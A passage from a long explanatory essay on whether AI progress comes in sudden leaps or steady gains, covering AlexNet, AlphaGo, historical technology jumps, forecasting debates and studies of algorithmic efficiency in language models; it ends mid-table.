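Most of AlexNet's parts were old. Researchers rediscovered its training method, backpropagation, and published it in 1986 (Hsu 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). Backpropagation compares a network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers, adjusting each connection to reduce the error. AlexNet was also a *convolutional* network, which applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture. Yann LeCun had shown in the late 1980s that such networks were very good at reading handwritten numbers. One newer part was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on a few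 of them.

The rest came from outside neural-network research. The web supplied the pictures, and gig workers labelled them for the ImageNet collection, completed in 2009. Graphics processors (GPUs), built for computer games, supplied the speed because they can do many multiplications at once, as training a network requires. From 2007, Nvidia's CUDA system made them easier to program for other purposes. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained the network on two GPUs in his bedroom at his parents' house. He spent a year adjusting its settings and retraining it.

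One full training run of AlexNet took five to six days and roughly 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of 1997, fifteen years earlier, performed about 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second, so in principle it could have completed the same run in six days. But that machine cost tens of millions of dollars, and nobody then had a million labelled photographs. A single run would not have been enough either. At five and a half days per run, Krizhevsky could complete about 66 in a year, whereas a processor thirty times slower would have limited him to two.

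On the insight view, AlexNet succeeded because of its choice of method. Nearly all computer vision researchers were refining hand-designed features, and no amount of that work would have produced AlexNet. A small group had kept working on neural networks through decades when the rest of the field rejected them. On the search view, the idea had been public for more than twenty years and succeeded only when data and cheap computing let people make it work.

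The best support for the search view here is DanNet, a network that Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained on GPUs. It won four image-recognition contests in 2011, on smaller datasets than AlexNet's. If AlexNet had needed a rare insight, two groups would probably not have had it within about a year of each other. But cheap GPUs explain the timing better than they explain why so few groups were ready to use them. Software lagged hardware by about three years, counting from when both CUDA and ImageNet were available.

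### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go programs that combined Monte Carlo tree search with hand-written rules had been improving by about one stone a year. In October 2015 AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in all five formal games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* quotes the president of the British Go Association, who called the victory over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength".

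AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. The first learned from about 30 million positions in human games to predict an expert's move, and then improved by playing against itself. The second learned to estimate who would win from a given position. The search used the first to choose which moves to examine and the second to evaluate the positions they led to.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned without human games. A single network started with random settings and played against itself. At each turn, a search guided by the network found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then trained to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner, which made the next round of search stronger. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee Sedol. DeepMind rated the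 versions of AlphaGo on the same scale as Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program.

| Program | Date | Rating | Chips used in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | before AlphaGo | about 1,930 | ordinary processors |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 of Google's AI chips |
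| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 of Google's AI chips |

In DeepMind's tests, a version of AlphaGo on a single machine gave Crazy Stone a four-stone head start and still won 77 percent of the games. At the trend rate of one stone a year, the first AlphaGo was more than four years ahead. That is about the size of AlexNet's jump, but AI Impacts would require a lead of ten stones to call it substantial. Later versions improved further, but in several steps.

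More computing power during play could not have produced this with the old method. Grace had found that doubling a Go program's computing power gave it a 65 percent chance of beating its former self, which corresponds to about 107 rating points. At that rate, Crazy Stone would have needed 11 doublings, or about 2,500 times its computing power, to reach the first AlphaGo's rating, and 30 doublings, or a billion times its computing power, to reach AlphaGo Zero's. Both figures are probably too low, because extra computing power brings smaller gains at higher levels of play.

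Nobody, however, could have trained AlphaGo Zero in 2006 by the method DeepMind used, even with its full design. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between those two systems, doubling every 3.4 months. Training AlphaGo Zero on the two graphics cards Krizhevsky used for AlexNet would have taken about 4,500 years. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* cites a statement by DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, that the company trained it on hardware that cost as much as $35 million and was shared with other projects.

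Brundage argued that AlphaGo may have come a few years ahead of the old trend, but that small teams with modest machines had set that trend. A forecaster who knew how much effort, data and hardware DeepMind was adding should have expected a departure from it. This is a fair point about Go, but it also means that a trend can break whenever a rich organisation takes an interest in a neglected problem.

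Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's claim, in their 2008 debate, that an intelligent system needs a great stock of detailed knowledge. He argued that it had used none of what people had learned about Go and, within days, played better for it. Hanson replied that a single large gain should change one's view of AI progress as little as a single large earthquake changes one's view of earthquakes, though two in a row would mean more. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he accepted that AlphaGo was a lump in AI progress but thought it in line with seventy years of innovation in computing.

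Whether AlphaGo was a leap also depends on who was watching. Its rating rose through many versions over several years inside DeepMind, but outsiders saw only the finished matches, so to them a program that could challenge professionals seemed to appear suddenly. AlphaGo's main parts (tree search, convolutional networks and fast chips) were all publicly available beforehand, and DeepMind was the first to combine them well with enough funding.

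The years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero are also the closest AI has come to a hardware overhang. AlexNet needed only two gaming graphics cards when millions existed. Researchers still took five years to scale up training compute 300,000-fold, because they had to raise money, connect many chips and find ways to train deeper networks. The surplus produced a steep climb with many intermediate systems.

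### How often technologies jump

Grace (2015) set out why people expect progress in AI in particular to jump. Software seems open to groundbreaking insights, intelligence might have simple ingredients, and nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm. To see how common jumps are elsewhere, AI Impacts collected records of 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

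*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and measured jumps from it in years of progress, as with AlexNet. It called a jump *robust* if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. It reported ten events that caused robust jumps of more than a century. One was the development of nuclear weapons, which caused a jump of about seven thousand years in the energy released by a given weight of explosive. Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps.

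AI Impacts (2015, last updated 2021) counted 20 trends with a jump equal to at least ten years of progress, and 12 with a large, robust jump. The sample overstates how often technology jumps, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to have them. Even so, large, robust jumps accounted for only about 14 percent of the progress in the sample.

Two of the trends, image recognition and the chess ratings described earlier, concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The study did not include Go. Grace acknowledged that two cases are too few to show that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies.

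The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the past. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But warship sizes had been growing faster and faster, and extending that curve reduces the jump to between 11 and 13 years.

Some jumps came from steady progress that did not show in the records until it crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have put the crossing-speed record about six years ahead of schedule. But aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as liners, so the first non-stop flight raised the record by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Anyone following the speed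 and range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

This is the threshold argument from the discussion of overhangs, supported by a historical example. Before 2012, neural networks were improving at tasks such as reading digits but were still too weak to hold the main record, like aeroplanes before 1919. AlexNet took that record in 2012, but it was only three to six years ahead of the earlier trend, a far smaller jump than the aeroplane's.

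Grace also found that trends in less important features of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. Of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as a change. A jump is therefore a sign that faster progress may follow, as it did after AlexNet.

### A test with citations

Hanson thinks lumpiness matters because it determines how much warning there will be. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it will come in a single lump at a random time, the chance it arrives next year is about half a percent, which he thought high enough to justify preparing now. If it needs thousands of small steps, the total time will vary much less, and it almost certainly won't arrive next year.

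In March 2018 Hanson proposed a way to check whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, reasoning that large advances should attract more citations than small ones. Earlier research had found that citations are distributed in nearly the same way in most disciplines once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. A few papers get many citations, but they account for a fairly small share of the total. If machine learning depended more on great leaps than other sciences do, its citations should be more concentrated in a few papers, but Hanson expected no such difference.

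He soon added his own objection, that citations may reflect a paper's rank in its field instead of the size of its contribution. Suppose one field has five papers worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of progress, and another has five worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500. If researchers always cite the best paper twice as often as the second best, and so on down the list, the two fields will have identical citation counts. Hanson thought it unlikely that researchers cite this way, but the uniformity across disciplines makes the objection hard to dismiss, since either all fields are equally lumpy or citations are a poor measure of lumpiness.

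Papers also attract citations because they already have many. The AlexNet paper had more than 172,000 by 2025, and many of those surely acknowledge a famous starting point. A third difficulty is that early steps may look worthless until the last one is in place. A reader of Hanson's proposal gave the example of the atomic bomb, where many small improvements produced no explosion until they were combined.

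Nobody seems to have published the comparison for recent machine-learning papers. In his 2019 interview, Hanson still relied on the general finding that the distribution is the same across fields. An unusual concentration would be some evidence for the insight view, but an ordinary distribution would be weak evidence for either view because of the problem with ranks.

### Which ideas win

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), drew a different lesson from the same history in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, he wrote, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and more general methods that made better use of growing computing power overtook them. Sutton said two kinds of method, search and learning, keep improving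 as computing gets cheaper.

AlphaGo Zero fits Sutton's claim closely, since it improved after DeepMind removed the human games. But the claim concerns which ideas succeed, and it is compatible with both the insight view and the search view. Someone still had to work out how a network could learn from its own search. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. Convolutional networks, for example, have a built-in human assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. If Brooks is right, researchers need insight into a problem's structure as well as better chips.

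In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a method often succeeds because it suits the available hardware and programming tools, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks did badly for decades on processors that carried out one instruction after another. They did well once the video game market had funded the development of chips that do many multiplications in parallel. She thought that chipmakers' growing specialisation in today's networks would make it more expensive to try anything different.

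Hooker's argument complicates the search view, because cheap computing makes trials practical only for ideas that suit the available hardware. It also shows a weakness in counting compute as a single quantity. A field can have plenty of FLOP per second and still lack hardware that runs a particular method well, so the method's supporters can't show that it works.

After AlexNet, researchers had a method that suited their chips, and Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how quickly that method improved. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they retrained a series of image-recognition networks and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain from 2012 to 2019.

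| Network | Year | Saving compared with AlexNet | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 2.6 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 | 1.8 |

GoogLeNet supplied nearly two-fifths of the improvement, counted in doublings, and the other four shared the rest, so progress was moderately lumpy. Several ideas contributed, including connections that skip layers, a way to keep signals inside a network within a steady range, and automatic searches for good designs. Hernandez and Brown did not isolate the effect of each.

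The figure of 44 is sensitive to small decisions about training. AlexNet came within 0.4 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the pictures. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30. Changing how fast the newer networks adjusted their connections often altered their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

The measurement also begins after the disputed leap, so it leaves out how much compute AlexNet itself saved. Nobody knows how much compute the older methods would have needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, or whether they could have matched it. Hernandez and Brown thought such first achievements probably account for more progress than the later savings. They suggested that scaling up an earlier game-playing network to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken a thousand times more compute. Studies that start from a working system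 therefore tend to make progress look smoother than it was.

They also combined their result with OpenAI's estimate of compute growth in the largest training runs. Up to 2018, compute had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency 25-fold, for a combined increase of 7.5 million-fold. Compute contributed about 18 doublings and methods fewer than 5. If the uncounted first achievements added another factor of 100 or more, as they thought possible, methods would account for at least 11 of about 29 doublings.

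### Forecasting with or without a jump

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, turned the case for continuous progress into a prediction about the economy. He expected the world's output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so the world would notice AI well before it became overwhelming. His main argument was that developers compete, so if a slightly worse AI would already be worth a great deal, somebody will probably build it first. He also argued that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is excellent at it.

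The rise of human beings looks like a counterexample to gradual progress, because our ancestors' brains changed modestly while their power over the world changed enormously. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build technology, so large, easy gains remained when that ability began to matter. AI developers pursue useful abilities directly, so they should leave fewer such gains. Go before 2015 and image recognition before 2012 are consistent with this, since few people had spent much money on either. The argument is weaker where a threshold hides progress, as it did with transatlantic flight.

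In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, of the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on smooth curves. She asked when people could afford to train a system that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, whereas Moravec had asked when they could afford to run a brain-sized program. She compared several biological estimates of the compute that training would require. If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, it has performed about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by adulthood. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution might have performed 10<sup>41</sup>. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on training a brain-sized network, and thought there was about an even chance that 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020.

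She then assumed that the requirement would fall as methods improved and that affordable compute would rise, much as in the two-curve example above. In a simplified version, the starting point is the largest language model of 2020, which took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, 38 doublings short of 10<sup>35</sup>. If affordable compute doubles every year and better methods halve the requirement every two and a half years, the gap closes by 1.4 doublings a year and the curves meet after 27 years. Cotra's full model gave a median date of around 2050.

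Yudkowsky attacked this approach in December 2021, in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the computation a brain uses has no fixed relation to the computation a machine needs, and compared the approach to predicting AI from the 20 watts a brain consumes. Moravec had used a similar method, and the dates he predicted had passed. Yudkowsky also thought the computation AI requires would fall through changes of method that nobody can predict from past trends, as it had when learning replaced hand-written rules. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did but declined to give a date.

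Critics of Cotra's model questioned what 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP "with 2020 methods" could mean. A method that stops improving beyond a certain size might never reach the required performance, just as the image classifiers of 2010 might never have matched AlexNet on the same pictures. One defence was that each method works well over some range of compute, and that researchers usually find a successor by the time hardware exceeds that range. This fits Go and vision reasonably well, but it assumes that researchers will keep finding successors in time, which is the point in dispute. Shulman, who had helped to formulate the overhang argument in 2010, defended compute as the best single guide because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the research workforce had grown by only a few.

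Events have supported parts of both positions. Training runs passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2022 without transforming the economy, so the lowest of Cotra's biological estimates, to which she had given little weight, was too low if taken literally. In the same year she brought her median forecast forward to about 2040. Yudkowsky had said her previous forecast was too late. But the progress that changed her mind came largely from more compute and from refinements to the *transformer*, a network design from 2017. It didn't require the kind of break with existing methods that Yudkowsky had emphasised.

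Christiano and Yudkowsky had also debated each other in late 2021, looking for events they would predict differently. They had trouble finding any, because their expectations for the next few years were fairly similar and they disagreed mainly about the final stage of AI development. Yudkowsky doubted that output would grow much before AI became extremely powerful, partly because regulation and habit would slow its use. World output was still growing by about 3 percent a year in 2025, which fits Yudkowsky's view and does not yet contradict Christiano's.

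Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement they could settle. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported systems that had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Yudkowsky was closer, but he had given the result only about twice the probability Christiano had, and both had thought it improbable. The result also came in steps, since Google DeepMind's systems had finished one point short of gold a year earlier, although they took up to three days on some problems.

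## 2022–2026: what language-model efficiency gains are made of

The progress that led Cotra to shorten her forecast came mainly from language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. After 2018, their training runs grew enormously and their methods improved. From 2024, researchers tried to separate the effects of these two changes and to determine whether the gains from better methods came from a few changes or many.

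### One trend through 231 models

For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, researchers from Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gathered about 231 models for which they could find the size, the amount of training text and the error on standard test passages. They started from a scaling law with two resources:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the error in predicting text. *N* is the number of *parameters*, the connection strengths that training adjusts, and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited resources, and *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants.

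The researchers then assumed that better methods make a later model behave as if it had more parameters and more training text, with each multiplier growing at a steady rate. They fitted the rates that best explain why newer models predict text better than older ones of the same size. Training compute is proportional to parameters times text (about 6*ND* FLOP), so the two rates add. If better methods effectively doubled the text every 12 months and the parameters every 24 months, the compute needed to reach a given error would halve every 8 months.

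The preferred version of the formula gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. A more often quoted figure from the same work is a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, though some later papers count it from 2012. That figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison within the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Small differences in the rate also compound over nine years. A halving time of 8.4 months would give a gain of about 7,400-fold, while 14.3 months would give about 190-fold and 4.5 months about 17 million-fold.

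Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same nine years. If both figures are accurate, methods supplied about 14 of 34 doublings and compute the other 20.

The largest single change of method was the *transformer*. Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. The standard kind was the *LSTM* (long short-term memory), which learns what to keep in the summary and what to drop. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. It compares each word directly with the other words in the passage and learns which of them matter. During training it can process every word at once, which suits graphics chips, whereas a recurrent network must finish one word before starting the next. Researchers had already added this comparison step, called *attention*, to recurrent translation programs in 2014, and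 the transformer removed the recurrent part.

To measure the transformer's contribution, the researchers assumed that using a transformer lowers a model's error by a fixed proportion. The best fit was 4.6 percent, equivalent to 7.2 times as much compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7). Counted in doublings, that is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain, or nearly two years of progress. By this estimate the transformer was important, but four-fifths of the gain came from elsewhere, apparently from a steady stream of smaller improvements.

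Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the formula treats all developers in a given year as equally good. Some have better methods, and developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. If developers with better methods use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress, whereas if better methods lead them to use less data, the fit overestimates it. In simulations with a true rate of 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and quality of method was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

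Some evidence suggests that the published rate of progress is too high. *β*, which describes how much extra data helps, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit to historical models. If the fitted value is too low, it understates the effect of extra data, so any fall in error looks equivalent to far too much data, and the rate of progress comes out about nine times too high. Correcting for this would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and shrink the nine-year gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

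Whitfill presented the factor of nine only as a first pass, since the two values of *β* could differ for many other reasons. The full correction is hard to believe, because later experiments found a gain larger than 3 even in tiny models. But the objection shows that a collection of published results can settle little, and Whitfill recommended experiments in which researchers assign the methods and the compute.

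### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues, also at MIT, ran such experiments and first published them in November 2025. They built a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and up-to-date parts. In each experiment, called an *ablation*, they swapped one part for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error.

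| Modern part | What it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after | Keeps signals in a steady range | 1.87 |
| Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | Sets the size of each adjustment separately | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks where each word stands in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | Changes how units respond to their inputs | 1.17 |
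| Modern learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of adjustments during training | under 1.05 |

Each of these changes improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their combined gain was smaller than the separate figures suggest. When the researchers reversed four of the changes at once, the network needed 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate gains multiply to 3.55. Likewise, the whole path from an LSTM to the modern transformer produced the 7.9-fold gain mentioned earlier, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. The researchers attribute this to the parts of a modern network being suited to one another. Similarly, a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it there would exaggerate how much the engine alone had improved.

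The experiments left out some improvements that are hard to test in small networks. Published estimates put the gain from better training text at up to 3-fold, from better ways of splitting text into pieces at about 1.6-fold, and from *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the network for each word, at about 2-fold. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76. The historical fit gave 22,000, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unaccounted for.

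### The transformer's advantage grows with compute

The missing factor could come from methods that save a larger fraction of compute in larger runs. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million on the same public web text. They estimated that no amount of training would bring the error below 1.9, subtracted that amount, and fitted a curve to the rest, the *reducible* error. It fell with compute *C* as *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for LSTMs and *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for modern transformers. Ten times the compute therefore removed 14 percent of an LSTM's reducible error and 19 percent of a transformer's.

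That difference makes the transformer's advantage grow with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the reducible error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gave a factor of about 77, not far from the 61 that Hernandez and Brown had found for translation. A transformer without the refinements made after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so those refinements hardly changed how well the design scales.

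They found another scale-dependent change in how developers divide compute between network size and amount of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger network. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would train a network 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text, outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times the parameters and a similar training budget. Kaplan's team erred partly because they tested small networks and left some parameters out of their count.

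Hoffmann's team found the Chinchilla rule by training more than 400 models and fitting curves to the results. This systematic search required a great deal of compute and led to one large correction, so Chinchilla fits neither a sudden insight nor an accumulation of small gains.

Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's published formula to calculate the efficiency gain from the correction, assuming that developers had followed Kaplan's rule before 2022. They then combined all their estimates at a training budget of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which was typical for notable models in 2023 but far below the largest that year.

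| Change | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 8.5 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the doublings, and the transformer alone accounts for 72 percent. Progress was therefore very lumpy by the definition used here. In the earlier study, the transformer's share was only a fifth because the formula assumed that its proportional advantage was the same at every model size. Any advantage that grew with model size would have appeared as general improvement over time.

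This is the best direct evidence for the insight view in language models, but the numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The networks in the experiments were thousands of times smaller than leading models, and Epoch AI, writing about an earlier version of the work, said it extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute. Widening the gap between the two exponents by a quarter raises the total to about 35,900, and narrowing it by a quarter lowers the total to about 485, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total in both cases.

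The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. Researchers similarly long thought plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. The 3.7-fold gain from Chinchilla is also uncertain in practice, because it is what a developer using Kaplan's rule would have gained, and no one knows which scaling rule many developers followed before 2022.

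### How one leap can look like steady progress

If one idea supplied most of the gain, the historical record might be expected to show a jump in 2017. It doesn't have to, because a scale-dependent method keeps gaining on the old one as compute grows. Suppose the reducible error of the old method is *pC*<sup>−*a*</sup> and that of the new method is *qC*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *b* is larger than *a*. Let *C′* be the compute with which the new method matches an old model that used *C*. Setting the two errors equal gives

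$$p\,C^{-a} = q\,(C')^{-b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C' = \left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,a/b}$$

and the compute-equivalent gain is

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}.$$

The first factor is a constant, so the gain grows as *C*<sup>1−*a*/*b*</sup>. Training budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. If *a*/*b* is 0.7, close to the 0.72 given by the fitted exponents for LSTMs and transformers, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 1.5, every year. The table assumes that the new method starts with a tenfold advantage and that no further algorithmic improvements follow.

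| Years after the new method | Compute | Gain over the old method | Gain over the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 17 | 23 | 1 |
| 4 | 280 | 54 | 1 |
| 6 | 4,700 | 127 | 1 |

A researcher who compared each year's models with the old method would report steady algorithmic progress of about 53 percent a year, while one who compared them with the new method would report none. Both would be right, but a forecaster could use only the second result to tell whether people are still finding better methods.

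Gundlach and colleagues give a real version of this example, using a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, because each model has the same twofold advantage over them. The gain from the Chinchilla correction also depends on scale. By their formula, it was 3.7-fold at the typical budget of 2023 and would be about 18-fold at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, even with no new discovery in between.

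The gain also depends on the direction of measurement. The calculation above measures how little compute the new method needs to match an old model. Measuring how much compute the old method would need to match a new model gives a gain that grows as *C*<sup>*b*/*a*−1</sup>, or 1.8-fold a year in the example. The earlier gains of 4 and 6 showed the same disagreement between measuring downwards and upwards, but here it widens every year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a related problem in image recognition. Early networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes methods seem to matter less, but they might need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard one, which makes methods seem to explain almost everything.

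A method whose advantage depends on scale doesn't have to cause a jump when it first appears. Older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than transformers in very small runs, so the two are equally efficient at some size, and switching near that size would bring little immediate gain. The number field sieve similarly took over the factoring records without a visible break. The transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM at 2017 budgets, but even a 77-fold gain equals only about four years of progress at three-fold a year. AlexNet and the first AlphaGo were jumps of similar size.

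One possible answer to Hanson's puzzle about why algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates is that new methods become useful only when machines are big enough. Solvers and chess programs gave this idea little support, but the transformer fits it better. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, all the changes they counted may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have supplied.

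Part of the measured progress would therefore stop if training runs stopped growing, however many researchers kept working. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence against inferring future algorithmic progress from past rates. Scale dependence also makes it harder to search for better algorithms. Developers test ideas in small runs because large ones are expensive, but an idea that pays off only at scale may look useless in a small run. Conversely, according to Epoch AI, an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale.

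### The contribution of better data

Neither the historical fit nor the scaling experiments measured the effect of better training text separately. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, doubts that changes in network design can explain all of the recorded efficiency gains. GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, use fairly similar algorithms, yet gains of tenfold a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Meanwhile, developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to text that they filter, rewrite and generate for the tasks they care about, and the largest companies now spend billions of dollars on data.

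Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a September 2026 experiment that directly compared the gains from better text and better model recipes. Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague took a published recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained networks on combinations of them with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. They scored the networks on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because error in predicting text depends on which text a network was trained on. Over the six years, better text brought a 12-fold gain and better recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain.

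Most of the newer collections select from the same archive of the web, so the improvement came largely from better filtering, which is the kind of progress the search view describes. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, uses a program trained to predict which pages will improve a model.

The two gains overlapped. Multiplied together, they come to 44-fold, but going from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 improved efficiency only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The podcast nevertheless concludes that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects accounts for 88 percent of the variation in test scores. The effects can be mostly independent in test scores even though the combined compute savings are smaller than the product of the separate ones.

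The comparison starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest design change and doesn't contradict the finding that the transformer supplied most of the gain since the LSTM. Careful filtering may also matter less for large networks, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without losing what they learn from good text. Large networks also need so much text that a strict filter would mean training them on the same pages dozens of times. Many changes to training recipes were valuable because they kept very large runs from failing, which an experiment of this size can't show.

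### Why the estimates run from 1.6 to 60

Several researchers have tried to measure the current rate from the test scores of leading models. Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so few cover both old and new models. To compare them anyway, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a single number for ability and each benchmark one for difficulty, and a model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that share tests with both. Epoch AI uses this method, on a different scale, for its Capabilities Index.

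To separate methods from compute, they looked at families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so comparing them shows how much ability rises with compute alone. This deals with part of Whitfill's objection. They attributed any further rise in ability among leading models to better methods or data. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year. But the estimate depended heavily on which family they used. It was fourfold with LLaMA 2 and twentyfold with LLaMA 3.1, and the full range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50.

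MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured efficiency gains more directly. For each of several levels of ability, it found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a trend line to them. The compute required fell 16-fold a year at the median, and about 60-fold in an average weighted toward the levels the author trusted most. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

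| Source | What it measures | Fall in compute per year |
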